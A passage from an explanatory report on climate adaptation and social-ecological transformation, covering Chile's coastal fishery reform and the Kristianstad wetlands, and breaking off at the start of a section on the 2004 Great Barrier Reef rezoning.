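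The definitions disagree most about the move inland. If the residents keep their boats, harbor and fishing grounds and only sleep three kilometers further from the sea, the town still lives off fish in the same way, and a resilience researcher could reasonably say that it has adapted. If they give up fishing for work in a nearby city, it has transformed. Under Pelling's scheme, the test is whether the social order changes. A council that moves everyone, compensates the landlords and leaves the tenants with nothing has kept the town's social order. But if the people of an informal settlement win legal title to their land as part of the plan for a higher wall, the town could be transforming even though no houses move.

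These disagreements also affect how researchers classify real projects. CoastAdapt, an Australian guide for coastal managers, gives the Thames Barrier and the Dutch Delta Works as examples of transformational adaptation. *Transformational adaptation* instead describes the existing Thames defenses as a system that planners will adjust incrementally for 25 years before they consider anything transformative. *Blind spots and actionable insights for urban governance of the climate–biodiversity–health nexus* classifies ordinary flood defenses as incremental. Researchers agree more about farming. *Incremental and transformational climate change adaptation factors in agriculture worldwide* treats a switch from wheat to maize as incremental, much as Walker and colleagues treated the switch from sheep to goats as adaptation.

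Some researchers no longer divide adaptation into only incremental and transformative. The study of urban governance adds a "reformistic" category between the two. *Four Principles of Transformative Adaptation to Climate Change-Exacerbated Hazards in Informal Settlements* rates projects on a five-step scale (regressive, coping, incremental, reformist, transformative), based partly on their effects on risk and equity. *Perspectives on transformational change in climate risk management and adaptation* finds that definitions still differ but increasingly place transformational change on a spectrum that begins with incremental change. Any count of transformational projects on a spectrum depends on where the researcher sets the cutoff.

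### How much adaptation is transformational?

Berrang-Ford, Siders and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic global stocktake of evidence on human adaptation to climate change*, used machine learning to screen 48,816 articles published between 2013 and 2019. They kept the 1,682 that documented adaptation people had carried out, and a network of 126 researchers extracted the evidence. They then rated each region and sector low, medium or high on four dimensions: depth (how far a response departs from existing practice), scope (how widely it reaches), speed (how quickly people carry it out) and limits (how far people overcome the constraints on adaptation).

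No region or sector rated high overall, and few rated medium. Depth was low almost everywhere. Farmers changed their irrigation, crop varieties or planting dates, and owners raised their buildings. Permanently relocating a village was one of the rare examples of great depth. Individuals or households were among the actors in 82% of the articles. About 80% described constraints, but there was little evidence that anyone had overcome them.

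These ratings describe whole regions and sectors, so they do not give the percentage of adaptations that were transformational. They also include speed as a criterion, which resilience researchers might not accept because their definitions do not include it. A town that spends 15 years planning a move may change more deeply than one that puts up a flood barrier in a year. Berrang-Ford and colleagues suspect a trade-off between scope and speed, which would make a high rating on every dimension hard to achieve. Academic articles may miss adaptation that governments and aid agencies describe only in their own reports. The team's own experts, asked how well the ratings matched the real world, pointed to reporting bias but broadly supported the finding that transformational adaptation is rare.

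Even a high rating would not have meant that people were safer. Only 58 of the articles seemed to formally assess whether a response had reduced risk, and on closer reading just 30 offered primary evidence that it had.

The IPCC also concluded, with high confidence, that few documented responses are widespread, rapid and deep at once. The UNFCCC repeated the low rating in 2025. But both draw on the same mapping of articles from 2013 to 2019, so they are not independent confirmation.

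A review cited by IIED (2025), a development research institute, suggests the opposite. It covered 210 studies from 64 countries and 3,292 responses by Indigenous peoples and local communities. In half the cases, the communities had fully or partly transformed their livelihoods. Both results can be right, because a few hundred families who give up herding may transform their livelihoods while barely changing the profile of their region. The review also counted partial transformation, which is a less demanding standard than the global review used.

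Governments' reports describe plans more than results. Under the first global stocktake of the Paris Agreement, 28% of the parties described planned transformational measures. The UN Environment Programme reviewed adaptation more broadly in 2025, using reports from almost 100 countries, as LSE's *Global progress on adaptation implementation* explains. The countries listed more than 1,600 actions. But according to LSE's *Adaptation does not keep pace with increasing climate impacts*, 75% of the information concerned hazards, priorities and intentions rather than implementation and its results.

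UNEP's 2026 report adds evidence that lack of money is likely one soft limit on adaptation. Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) reports that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. International public finance for adaptation was between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in 2024. Lack of money also holds back incremental adaptation, so the shortfall alone cannot explain why so little adaptation is transformational.

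### Keeping a later transformation possible

Incremental adaptation may be sensible while the risk is small, if people can still change course later. Adaptation pathways are a way to plan for this. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out a formal version in 2013. Planners list the possible actions, estimate the conditions under which each would stop meeting their objectives, and work out which actions could follow which. They also choose what to monitor and a trigger point at which to start preparing the next action.

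The trigger has to come well before the current defense fails. Suppose the fishing town's wall will protect it until the sea has risen by 50 centimeters, and that moving inland would take 20 years. If the sea rises by 5 millimeters a year, it will rise 10 centimeters during the move, so the town has to start when the rise reaches 40 centimeters, 80 years from now. If the sea rises by 10 millimeters a year, the trigger falls to 30 centimeters and the town reaches it in 30 years. A fixed trigger could leave people behind a failing wall, so planners need to revise the trigger as the evidence changes. On the Eyre Peninsula in South Australia, the regional plan calls for a review every two or three years.

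London's plan for the Thames Estuary works on a similar principle. The Environment Agency based it on a sea-level rise of one meter, with up to 2.6 meters possible. The agency expects to enlarge and replace the tidal defenses after 25 years of incremental adjustment. Planners would consider building a higher barrier elsewhere or moving development off the floodplain only after 2060, depending on how far the climate has changed. Abel, Wise and colleagues applied pathways to the Murray-Darling Basin.

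An incremental step can also make a later transformation harder. Kates and colleagues describe how levees reduce frequent small floods, which raises the value of the land behind them and attracts more building. Eventually a larger flood overtops the levee and destroys far more than the earlier floods would have. Suppose the fishing town's buildings are worth $100 million and any flood would destroy them all. A higher wall cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, so the average loss falls from $5 million a year to $500,000. The town then grows until its buildings are worth $300 million. If the rising sea brings the chance of a flood back to 1 in 20, the average loss becomes $15 million a year, and the town has three times as much property to move or abandon.

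Suppose instead that the council had banned additional building behind the wall. The average loss would have returned to $5 million, and the town would have had no more property to move than before. The wall's effect on the town's later options therefore depends on the building rules that go with it. A council can also prepare for a move by reserving land inland, paying into a relocation fund each year, or adopting rolling easements, which allow people to use coastal land only until the sea reaches it.

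Other effects are harder to offset. Large public defenses can make households less willing to protect or insure themselves. Legal rights can also commit people to old arrangements. In 1922 the Colorado River Compact divided the river's water among American states so that users could invest in waterworks with confidence, but climate change has undermined the stability they counted on. Relocating some people also doesn't stop others from moving into danger. After the Mississippi flood of 1993, communities relocated, but development elsewhere on the floodplain put more property at risk. When Kates and his co-authors wrote, there was still little research on how strong such effects might be behind a structure like the Thames Barrier.

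*Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* finds agreement that people will at some point need to switch from incremental to transformational strategies, but little reflection on how they can do it. Wise and colleagues made a related criticism in 2014, arguing that most pathway plans assumed a clear decision-maker with agreed goals and paid too little attention to the interests and institutions that make people vulnerable. For example, if the owners of seafront property control the council and would lose most from relocation, the sea can rise past the trigger point without anyone starting to leave.

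## How do deliberate transformations come about?

Deliberate transformations tend to begin with years of preparation and then move quickly when a crisis or a change of government makes reform possible. Per Olsson, Carl Folke and their colleagues in Stockholm developed this account from a study of the wetlands around the Swedish town of Kristianstad. *Building Transformative Capacity for Ecosystem Stewardship in Social–Ecological Systems* (Olsson, Bodin and Folke, 2010) divides the process into three phases: people prepare for change, navigate the transition to a new arrangement, and then build that arrangement's resilience. A window of opportunity, a short period in which a large reform is possible, links the first phase to the second.

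*Studying the complexity of change* (Moore, Tjornbo and colleagues, 2014) breaks each phase into smaller steps, drawing on research into social movements, social innovation and technological change. *A Theory of Transformative Agency in Linked Social-Ecological Systems* (Westley, Tjornbo and colleagues, 2013) matches each phase to the kinds of people most useful in it. The table combines the two papers.

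| Phase | Steps | People most needed |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for change | Work out what is wrong, imagine alternatives, gather support and experiment | Keepers of knowledge, interpreters, visionaries |
| Navigating the transition | Select an alternative, learn from the trials, adopt it widely | Experimenters, brokers, facilitators |
| Building resilience | Make the new practice routine, extend it to other scales, stabilize it | Policy entrepreneurs, advocates, organizers, followers |

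Moore and her co-authors expect the phases to overlap in some real cases and to come in a different order in others.

### Preparing for change

The people who prepare a transformation are often not the ones in charge. The ecologist Lance Gunderson drew attention to shadow networks, informal groups that develop alternatives outside the official decision process. Officials may take part without representing their agencies, so they can discuss ideas that their employers would reject. *Water RATs (resilience, adaptability, and transformability) in Lake and Wetland Social-Ecological Systems* (Gunderson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2006) examined lakes and wetlands in Florida, Wisconsin and Sweden. It found that such networks help people learn and can counter bureaucratic inertia, corruption and the control of information. Trust and leadership seemed to matter most.

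A network needs knowledge of the ecosystem, support, and somewhere to try its ideas on a small scale. Without trials, its members have only a vision to offer when politicians start looking for a solution. Agreement on a preferred future rarely leads anyone to carry it out, and Moore and her co-authors criticize the common assumption in participatory planning that it will.

Preparation can also be confrontational. On Canada's west coast, scientific arguments for protecting the Great Bear Rainforest had done little to persuade the authorities. Environmental groups campaigned among the international buyers of its timber until several large contracts were canceled. The premier of British Columbia had called the environmentalists enemies of the state, but after the cancellations he and the timber companies were willing to negotiate. Westley and colleagues use this case to show that people who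 want a transformation can weaken the existing system themselves. Others gather allies, money and evidence while they wait for an outside shock.

Preparation may take a long time. In Hungary, scientists, local activists and people inside government spent several decades building a loose network around alternatives to the country's river management, and in 2008 they were still trying to understand what kept the old approach in place. Preparation can also leave people out. Moore and colleagues object that the original three-phase account includes too little about power and doesn't make clear who should do the preparing. Whoever leads this phase decides which problems count, and may overlook the people whom the chosen solution would harm.

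### Using a window of opportunity

The idea of a policy window comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how issues reached the agenda of the US federal government in the 1970s and 1980s. He described three largely independent streams. In the first, people compete to have their problems taken seriously. In the second, specialists work on policies, often for years and sometimes before anyone has a problem the policies could solve. The third is politics, including elections, public mood and changes of government. A major reform becomes likely when someone joins a recognized problem to a workable policy while the politics are favorable. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who do this. They usually need to have the policy ready, since the window may close before they can write one.

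Windows of opportunity for transformation vary in length. Starting in 1970, the United States passed environmental laws in rapid succession for about five years. Olsson and colleagues describe this period as one of exceptional public concern, political mobilization and agreement among legislators. An election or a fishery collapse may open a much shorter window.

Westley and her co-authors use three terms from the organizational researcher Silvia Dorado to describe the context before and after a shock. Before the shock, the context is opaque, meaning that a few established organizations dominate and there is little room for anything new. Just afterwards it becomes hazy, because the old rules have lost their authority, nobody knows what will replace them, and money and people are scattered. Leaders do the most good at this point by bringing the parties together and helping them agree on what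 has happened. As new organizations and partnerships form, the context becomes transparent, and brokers can start to attach money and political support to particular proposals.

Bridging organizations, which connect local people with authorities and experts at other levels, are useful throughout this phase. A village that has found a better way to manage its fishery cannot change national law alone, and a ministry may never hear of the village's trial. A bridging organization can report the results to the ministry and bring legal authority or money back to the village.

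In the Great Bear Rainforest, the parties eventually agreed on five points. They would manage the forest as an ecosystem, protect more of it, set up a joint scientific panel and develop an economy less dependent on extracting resources. The First Nations, the region's Indigenous peoples, would negotiate with the government as equals. Environmental groups also committed to finding $120 million for sustainable economic development. The money came from private donors, foundations and the provincial and federal governments, and Westley and her co-authors think the agreement might never have got started without it.

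This phase can fail in several ways. If nobody chooses between the competing ideas, supporters spread their money and effort too thinly. If powerful groups dominate the choice, they may pick the option that requires them to give up the least. Existing institutions can block a proposal that has expert backing, as has happened to marine zoning in the United States. People can also adopt an arrangement that works socially but harms the ecosystem. Olsson and his co-authors give the example of cooperatives formed by coastal fishers in Belize, which did well economically but led to overharvesting of lobster and conch.

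### Making the new arrangement last

A new arrangement is fragile while it depends on its founders' enthusiasm. Supporters make it durable by writing it into law, giving it a regular budget and hiring staff to run it. This work takes different skills from a visionary's, so the leaders often change. Moore and her co-authors also distinguish between scaling out, or repeating a practice in more places, and scaling up, or changing the rules or institutions at another level. For example, a hundred villages may copy a fishing reserve, but each may still lose its reserve if national law lets any boat fish there.

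Opponents of a reform usually remain after it passes. They can weaken it gradually by redefining its terms, and its supporters have to keep resisting this. They can also overturn it, as the government did in part of the Savé Valley Conservancy, whose neighbors had gained few rights from the reform.

The more firmly people establish a new arrangement, the harder it is to change when conditions change again. A successful third phase has to leave room for people to keep experimenting, which is difficult once money, staff and careers depend on the new routine.

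### Five regions compared

*Shooting the Rapids* (Olsson, Gunderson and colleagues, 2006) compares attempts in five regions to move towards adaptive governance, a flexible form of management in which resource users, officials and scientists learn from the ecosystem's responses. The regions were the Kristianstad wetlands, the Everglades in Florida, the Northern Highlands Lake District in Wisconsin, the Mae Nam Ping river basin in Thailand and the Goulburn-Broken catchment in Australia. All five cases involve water management. They were not a random sample, because the team included researchers who had long worked in some of the regions, such as Gunderson in the Everglades and Stephen Carpenter on Wisconsin's lakes.

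Kristianstad is the clearest success among the five. Its reformers built up knowledge and contacts before the political opening came, then created a new organization to manage the wetlands. From all five cases, Olsson and colleagues concluded that shadow networks supply new ideas and leaders find or create opportunities to use them. Good leaders could work across levels of government, coordinate networks, explain what was known and reconcile different problems.

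This is a plausible reading, but five cases are too few to separate the effect of leadership from the effects of other differences between the regions. The regions are in four countries, with different political systems, ecosystems and degrees of conflict over water. A good leader in Kristianstad may have had an easier task than an equally good one in the Everglades.

### Chile's coastal fisheries

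Chile is a fuller test of the sequence because the change was nationwide and its stages are well documented. *Navigating transformations in governance of Chilean marine coastal resources* (Gelcich, Hughes and colleagues, 2010) traces the change through the fishery for loco, a large edible sea snail that was historically the country's most valuable shellfish.

Until 1974, divers landed about 2,000 to 6,000 tons of loco a year, most of it eaten in Chile. The military government that took power in 1973 then opened the economy and adopted an exchange-rate policy that made exports more profitable. More than 15,000 divers moved up and down the coast in search of loco and came into conflict with local fishers. Because anyone could fish anywhere, a diver who left a snail to grow would probably lose it to another diver. Landings fell between 1980 and 1988, restrictions failed to stop illegal catches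 and smuggling, and the government closed the fishery from 1989 to 1992.

Meanwhile, scientists had been studying what happened when people stopped fishing. Universities ran two small reserves, five hectares at Las Cruces and ten at Mehuín. Research there from 1981 to 1988 showed that harvesting controlled the number of loco, which determined what else lived on the rocks. Without loco, mussels of little commercial value took over. When harvesting stopped, loco, sea urchins, limpets and algae could recover within three to five years.

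In 1989, scientists from Las Cruces and the fishers' association at Quintay set up a trial area of about 52 hectares, where the fishers voluntarily stopped fishing. Two other fishing coves followed. In these areas, loco grew larger, and divers caught more for the same effort and spent less time traveling and searching. Fishers and scientists came to agree that local associations should have exclusive rights to the seabed and the duty to look after it.

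The fishers also had a national confederation, which the dictatorship had suppressed for 16 years but which survived as what Gelcich and colleagues call a shadow network. It regrouped as democracy returned in 1990 and acted as a bridging organization, carrying the results of three local trials into national politics. All of Kingdon's streams had now come together: a collapsed fishery, a tested policy, and a new government. In 1991 Chile passed a fisheries law that reserved a zone five nautical miles wide along about 2,500 kilometers of coast for small-scale and mid-sized fishing boats. The law also let registered associations hold exclusive rights to areas of seabed.

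The trials were still incomplete when the window opened. The law passed in 1991, only two years after the Quintay trial began, and stocks in the reserves had needed three to five years to recover. Politicians had several years of results from the reserves and the fishers' support, but could not yet point to a full recovery in the trial areas.

The transition continued after the law passed, as fishers, officials, scientists and politicians argued over the details for six more years. Meanwhile, Chile tried a national loco quota, which was expensive to run and easy for divers to evade. The government granted the first official management area in 1997. An association that wants an area must pay rent, commission a baseline survey and submit a management plan. Universities or consultants check the stocks each year, and fishers typically take 15% to 25% of them. Snails left on the seabed still belong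 to the association the next year, so fishers now benefit from restraint in a way they did not before.

By 2010 there were 707 such areas, covering more than 1,100 square kilometers. The targeted species were larger and more abundant inside them than in open areas, where anyone could fish, and national loco landings had stabilized at about their level before the export boom. This was a transformation by the minimum standard that Moore and her co-authors propose, which requires both social and ecological elements to change at more than one scale. But the comparison with open areas probably overstates the benefit, because some of the difference may come from fishing that moved into them. Gelcich and his co-authors report that open areas had become scarce and overexploited, which hurt divers who belonged to no association.

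The results for larger boats are harder to interpret. Mid-sized boats increased their catch from about 200,000 tons in 1991 to 1.84 million in 2008, while the industrial fleet's catch fell from about 6 million tons to 1.4 million. Their combined catch fell by almost half. Gelcich and his co-authors think the reforms counteracted overfishing, but landings can fall either because limits are tighter or because there are fewer fish.

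The third phase was the weakest. Poaching continued, guarding the areas became more expensive, and fishers' incomes from them varied. Many people treated the creation of the areas as the end of the process, so fishers and scientists learned less from each other than they had during the trials. Although the policy had come out of experiments, it gave fishers few legal ways to experiment and included no formal review procedure.

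### Legal authority

Chile's six-year delay illustrates why informal networks need legal backing. Between 1991 and 1997, associations that wanted to manage their own seabed could do so only informally, with help from university biologists. According to Chaffin, Garmestani and colleagues (2016), in *Transformative Environmental Governance*, such collaborations remain temporary and lack a lasting claim to authority unless institutions also change. They distinguish adaptive governance, which tries to keep a system in a desirable regime, from transformative governance, which tries to move it into a better one. Transformative governance requires greater tolerance of risk, large investments and changes in economic and political power. For example, an agency with the legal authority to adjust a quota may not have the authority to decide who owns the right to fish.

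DeCaro, Schlager and Frimpong Boamah (2025) argue in *The State-reinforced self-governance framework* that governments can support adaptive and transformative governance by strengthening people's capacity to organize and cooperate. The framework builds on the work of Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. Analysts can use its design principles and classification of institutional capacities to identify where existing law and policy enable or obstruct change.

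Chile's government issued a special decree for the first trial area and later gave associations enforceable rights, but its rules then made new trials difficult. A legal diagnosis before 1997 might have revealed the missing review procedure. DeCaro and colleagues illustrate their principles with cases from different systems, so their framework is better regarded as a way to diagnose institutions than as proof that any particular law leads to transformation.

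### Is the account only clear in hindsight?

Most of the evidence comes from transformations that succeeded. *Navigating the back loop* (Biggs, Westley and Carpenter, 2010), for example, is based on three local transformations in freshwater management. In the same year, Olsson, Bodin and Folke illustrated transformative capacity with Kristianstad and the Great Barrier Reef, but not the other four regions from the 2006 comparison.

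This makes it hard to tell what causes success. Suppose that 80 out of 100 regions with failing fisheries have a shadow network, and that ten of the 100 transform. Even if the networks make no difference, about eight of those ten regions will have one. A researcher who visits only the ten will find networks in most of them and may conclude that they are essential. Olsson and his co-authors compare transformations to new businesses, few of which survive their first phase. Founders of failed businesses may also have had vision, energy and good contacts.

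Judging the role of leaders raises a similar problem. People who remember a successful reform can easily credit it to whoever was most visible, and some of the researchers took part in the events they studied. Juan Carlos Castilla, who co-wrote the Chilean study, had worked on the effects of excluding fishers from the shore since the 1980s. He knew the history first-hand, but he was also assessing a reform that his own research had helped bring about. Chaffin and his co-authors reserve the term "true transformation" for changes that result directly from human vision, planning and action. Researchers who choose their cases by that definition will find human agency in all of them.

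Westley and her co-authors have a partial reply. They argue that the work is spread over many people, who take over from one another as conditions change, rather than done by a single heroic leader. This fits Chile, where no single person did all the work of researching the ecology, rebuilding the confederation and negotiating the law. Spreading the work over many people also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any group of active people will include some who interpret, broker or organize. Researchers could still check one prediction of the theory, that transformations should fail to achieve what people want if nobody does the work of one of the stages. Westley and her co-authors call for studies of such cases and say their theory still needs testing.

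Windows of opportunity are easier to identify afterwards, since historians may not mention an election unless a reform succeeded after it. Some can be foreseen, however. Chileans voted against extending Pinochet's rule in October 1988, so the fishers had more than a year's notice of a new government, and supporters of rezoning the Great Barrier Reef hurried their plan through parliament before the 2004 federal election. Recognizing the current phase of a transformation is harder. Gelcich and his co-authors could not tell whether newer collaborations between Chilean fishers and scientists were strengthening the 1991 system or preparing its replacement, and thought that only a historical perspective would settle it.

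A stronger test would select regions by the shock they faced, whether or not they went on to transform successfully. Researchers could take many regions that faced the same fishery collapse or change of government, record which already had networks, trials and legal authority, and follow them all. The 2006 comparison is a step in that direction because it looks at the results of different actions in several places, but it is too small to show how much each part of the preparation matters.

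## Was the Kristianstad wetland reform a transformation?

The three-phase account of transformation grew out of research on the wetlands around Kristianstad, a town of about 28,000 people in southern Sweden. The municipality has managed these wetlands in a new way since 1989, but the wetlands and the farms around them have changed much less. Whether the reform was a transformation therefore depends on which part of the system people mean.

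### Decline in a protected wetland

The Helge å river flows past Kristianstad between two shallow lakes on its way to the Baltic Sea. Its level at the town varies by an average of 1.4 meters over the year, and it floods the meadows on its banks in autumn and early spring. For centuries, farmers have grazed cattle and cut hay on most of this land in summer. Grazing and mowing hold back reeds and willow, and the floods leave wet ground where wading birds can feed.

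In 1958 the municipal health committee considered the "waterlogged swamps" a health risk and wanted them cleared, according to a short history from Kristianstads Vattenrike Biosphere Reserve, as the area is now known. By 1974 the wetlands were on the list of internationally important sites under the Ramsar Convention, a wetlands treaty, according to the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment's *Kristianstad Wetlands, Sweden*, part of a worldwide study of ecosystems.

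The listing did not stop the decline. Olsson, Schultz and colleagues, in *Social networks for ecosystem management*, report that in the 1980s people from several local organizations noticed fewer birds, lakes choked with nutrients and plants, and farmers making less use of the flooded meadows. Protected status can prevent a meadow from being drained without ensuring that anyone cuts the hay.

Many of the people who knew the wetlands best were volunteers. A later survey, *Enhancing ecosystem management through social-ecological inventories*, found several hundred active members in ten local groups, who looked after sites and kept long-term records of species. In the 1980s, however, the groups and authorities mostly worked separately.

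### One proposal for the whole wetland

Sven-Erik Magnusson, who had worked at the county museum, brought them together. He collected what people in the emerging network knew, linked projects that were already running, and drew up goals for the river's entire lower catchment. His proposal covered nature conservation, environmental protection, tourism, education and an outdoor museum. He presented conservation as a way to develop the town, so even politicians with no interest in birds could see a reason to support it.

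The municipality's 1989 decision came through a personal contact. The network had already gathered knowledge, supporters and possible funding, which helped Magnusson reach a leading local politician at the right moment. A small group of residents then persuaded the municipal executive board to adopt the plan and hire a director, and Magnusson got the job. Olsson and colleagues call this a window of opportunity, but the network partly opened it, so the case is a weaker test of Kingdon's idea than Chile's return to democracy.

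### An office without legal powers

The new organization was the Ecomuseum Kristianstads Vattenrike (*Vattenrike* means roughly "water realm"). It was mainly a small municipal office, but it also ran trails, footbridges and outdoor exhibitions. *Trust-building, Knowledge Generation and Organizational Innovations* (Hahn, Olsson and colleagues, 2006) gives the fullest description of how it worked as a bridging organization.

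It reported directly to the municipal executive board but could not make or enforce rules. In the early 2000s it cost the municipality 1.8 million kronor (about €200,000) a year, which paid for the office, Magnusson and two other people. It coordinated about 20 projects involving some 200 people. Much of the money for the projects came from outside funders such as the county, the national environmental agency, the conservation group WWF and the EU's farm subsidies. Government programs had built most of the trails and exhibitions during the recession of the early 1990s.

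The staff usually worked out which land was most valuable, then visited its owners to look for a project both sides would want. In 1989 they chose six areas of flooded meadow to restore by clearing bushes and reeds and fencing the land for cattle. One interested landowner provided the pilot case. The Ecomuseum encouraged local newspapers to report the results, and landowners outside the six areas began to ask for projects of their own.

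The same approach helped with cranes, which began arriving in larger numbers in 1997 and eating newly sown grain. Birdwatchers loved them, but farmers drove around their fields trying to chase them away. By December, the Ecomuseum had brought birdwatchers and three farmers together in a working group. In 1998 a farmer spread grain to lure the cranes away from the crops, but they ignored it, so he started putting it where they had already landed. The cranes now have a regular feeding site, which draws 12,000 to 15,000 visitors a year, and a local bird club counts the cranes so that the organizers can adjust the amount of food.

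The Ecomuseum chose its partners carefully. Magnusson preferred not to invite opponents at the start, expecting them to change their minds once they saw that their neighbors were content. The goal of enhancing the ecosystem was fixed in advance, and people could join if they accepted it. The staff had to work with whoever was there only in an advisory group on nature conservation, which commented on land-use plans. Selecting participants this way probably made cooperation easier, but it also means that harmony within the projects is poor evidence of agreement across the municipality.

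The Ecomuseum never threatened its partners with the law, but it used legal protection to make their voluntary work last. The area of nature reserves grew from 182 hectares in 1989 to more than 3,500 in 2004, with help from the county and the national environmental agency. One farmer was wary of reserves because they transfer management rights to the county. Hans Cronert, who worked half-time for the county and half-time for the municipality, replied that a reserve remains even if a committed farmer dies or sells the land.

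### What the early studies could establish

Hahn and colleagues did their research in 2002 and 2003. They interviewed the three core staff members repeatedly, as well as three landowners whom other farmers and the staff had pointed out. They checked the interviews against project documents, municipal records, maps and newspaper clippings, and held shorter conversations with officials, other farmers and local associations. They adapted their map of the meadow project's network from one that Magnusson had drawn after meetings with them. The network ranged from landowners to partners in Poland and Denmark.

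These methods are better suited to showing how the Ecomuseum operated than to judging its success, since all three landowners were taking part in its projects. Magnusson, Cronert and a third colleague also sat on the advisory board of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment's study of the area, which involved many of the same researchers.

The social results are still fairly convincing. One landowner said he had been almost afraid of the authorities before the project and now felt they were all in the same boat. About 150,000 people a year visited the wetlands. Hahn and his co-authors added that they could not tell whether individual attitudes had changed more widely.

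Most of the early ecological evidence concerns restored land, new reserves and particular species. The Ecomuseum's annual report, *Verksamhet 1999*, describes three stork chicks raised by a wild male and a female released from captivity, the first to fledge in the wild there since 1940. This was an achievement, but breeding by reintroduced storks is weak evidence of the condition of the wetland as a whole.

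### The record since 2005

In June 2005 the area became a UNESCO biosphere reserve, a designation for places that try to combine conservation with development. The Ecomuseum became the Biosphere Office, which still has no regulatory authority. UNESCO requires a review every ten years. Wettemark, Sykes and colleagues (2025) wrote the latest, *Kristianstads Vattenrike Biosphere Reserve. Periodic Review 2015–2025*. They work for the office, so their praise for it deserves some caution, but they also report a good deal that has gone badly.

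The organization's unit now has 15 permanent employees and a budget of 17.8 million kronor. The budget is about ten times what it was in the early 2000s, partly because of inflation and a visitor center that opened in 2010. Between 2015 and 2025, the unit built or restored 185 hectares of wetland. The biosphere reserve now contains 42 nature reserves, which cover about 6% of its area.

The ecological results are mixed. Otters have returned after the species recovered from pollution across Sweden, and catfish are well established in the river. The share of the municipality's water bodies in good condition has risen from 20% to about 35%. Nutrient levels have fallen slightly but remain high or very high in many waters. Willow is spreading faster over the low-lying land, and breeding geese on Lake Hammarsjön have dropped from about 800 pairs to 70 in 20 years.

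Wading birds, which the flooded meadows are supposed to benefit, have done worst. Their numbers began to fall in the early 2000s, around the time of the interviews that made the case famous. Gunnarsson, Hessel and Ottvall (2013), in *Bristande födotillgång och torrare vårar på strandängarna i Kristianstads Vattenrike*, investigated food shortages and drier springs as possible causes. The black-tailed godwit has probably not raised any young in the area in recent years, according to the conservation chapter of the 2025 review. The review's foreword lists the godwit among the species whose conditions have improved, but the chapter is the better guide because it deals with breeding rather than with conservation efforts in general.

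Blaming the office for all of this would be unfair, because waders are declining across most of Sweden and Europe, and nobody has compared Kristianstad with a similar wetland that had no Ecomuseum. The number of red-listed species recorded in the reserve rose from 775 to 947 between the two reviews, but that could mean more species are in trouble, surveyors found more of them, or both.

The office seems to learn from its failures. It built forest wetlands to make the region's increasingly brown water clearer, measured the results, and found that in some cases the water had become browner.

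### What changed and what stayed the same

The wetland and its farms are still the same kind of system by the identity criterion. The same state variables, such as grass, reeds, willow and livestock, still describe the meadows, and flooding, grazing and nutrients still control which plants dominate. Farmers grazed or mowed about 1,600 hectares of flooded meadow in the early 2000s and about 1,700 in 2025. The Ecomuseum's purpose was to preserve the wetland's ecological and cultural values and restore those that had been lost. Ranchers in the Savé Valley gave up cattle, whereas farmers in Kristianstad received help to keep cattle on the meadows.

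Clearing a thicket and returning it to pasture can be a regime shift for that patch of land, but it maintains an old regime for the landscape as a whole. Both count as adaptability in the 2004 version of the theory.

The economy has also kept its basic form. In their application to UNESCO, *Kristianstads Vattenrike Biosphere Reserve Nomination form*, Magnusson, Magntorn and colleagues described farming as the main activity on the surrounding plain and as essential to conserving the landscape. Farms have since merged and grown larger. A 2016 survey found that tourists who came mainly for the wetlands or their visitor center spent 31 million kronor in the municipality, or about 400 kronor for each resident of the reserve. This spending is useful extra income but has not replaced farming.

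Governance changed much more. Before 1989, no single office was responsible for responding across the whole wetland when, for example, a birdwatcher recorded a decline. Afterwards one office had that responsibility, and it had contacts among farmers, scientists and several levels of government. This created a feedback that had been weak or missing, in which people noticed a problem, the office gathered those affected, and they tried something and watched the result. The coordinator of the biosphere reserve now sits on the steering group for the municipality's land-use planning. But landowners kept their property, and elected politicians and the county kept their legal powers.

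The reform therefore transformed how people govern the wetland, and they used the new arrangement mainly to adapt the wetland. This is close to what Hahn and his co-authors claimed, since they described a transformation in how the municipality approached ecosystems. The reform falls short of the minimum standard that Moore and her co-authors proposed, because the ecosystem changed too little. The Ecomuseum may well have kept willow from overgrowing many more meadows, which the figures would not show, but preventing such a loss counts as adaptability rather than transformation.

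### One leader and a strong municipality

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment listed dependence on a few key individuals and on EU farm subsidies among the area's main vulnerabilities. The dependence on individuals was partly tested when Carina Wettemark took over as coordinator in 2013. The organization has kept its political support and grown since then. Magnusson had resisted placing the Ecomuseum inside an ordinary administration because he feared this would put an extra layer between it and its partners. It is now a unit within a municipal department and has survived the change. The arrangement can therefore outlast its founder, but one successful case is not enough to tell whether anyone else could have started it.

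Magnusson also had an unusually good base in a Swedish municipality. Swedish municipalities plan land use, do much of the practical work of managing land and generally own a lot of it. An office with no legal powers can achieve more when its parent organization has many such powers. A similar office under a weak local government might be just as good at building trust but have far less to offer farmers.

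The method also depends on finding projects that benefit everyone. Hahn and his co-authors thought that more controversial issues would require a rare kind of political leadership. Patient conversation about shared benefits would probably have achieved little in the Savé Valley, where people were fighting over who should own the land.

Even in Kristianstad, the municipality cannot control some of the most important variables. The reserve covers less than a quarter of the Helge å catchment, and much of the water and nutrients comes from upstream. The office has started to work upstream too, where it has 88 of its 185 hectares of new and restored wetland. But it can do little about the drier springs, which now leave the meadows without standing water when the waders need it.

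## What did the 2004 rezoning of the Great Barrier Reef transform?

Unlike the Kristianstad office, the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority (GBRMPA) has legal powers over the area it manages. Australia's federal parliament created the marine park in 1975, when people worried about oil drilling, mining and outbreaks of coral-eating starfish. The park covers 344,000 square kilometers off the coast of Queensland, and the authority divides it into zones with different rules. In a no-take zone, people may sail and dive but may not fish or collect anything. On July 1, 2004, a new zoning plan increased the share of the park in no-take zones from less than 5% to just over 33%. GBRMPA's *The Representative Areas Programme* puts this area at more than 115,000 square kilometers.

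The increase was much smaller on the reefs, which make up only about 6% of the park and already contained most of the old no-take zones. According to GBRMPA's *Biophysical Operational Principles*, a technical sheet from 2002, 21% of the reef area was already closed to fishing. *Adaptive management of the Great Barrier Reef* (McCook, Ayling and colleagues, 2010) puts the figure after the rezoning at 32%. Most of the newly closed area was therefore sand, seagrass and deeper water between the reefs, which the earlier plans had largely left open to fishing.

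### A sample of every habitat

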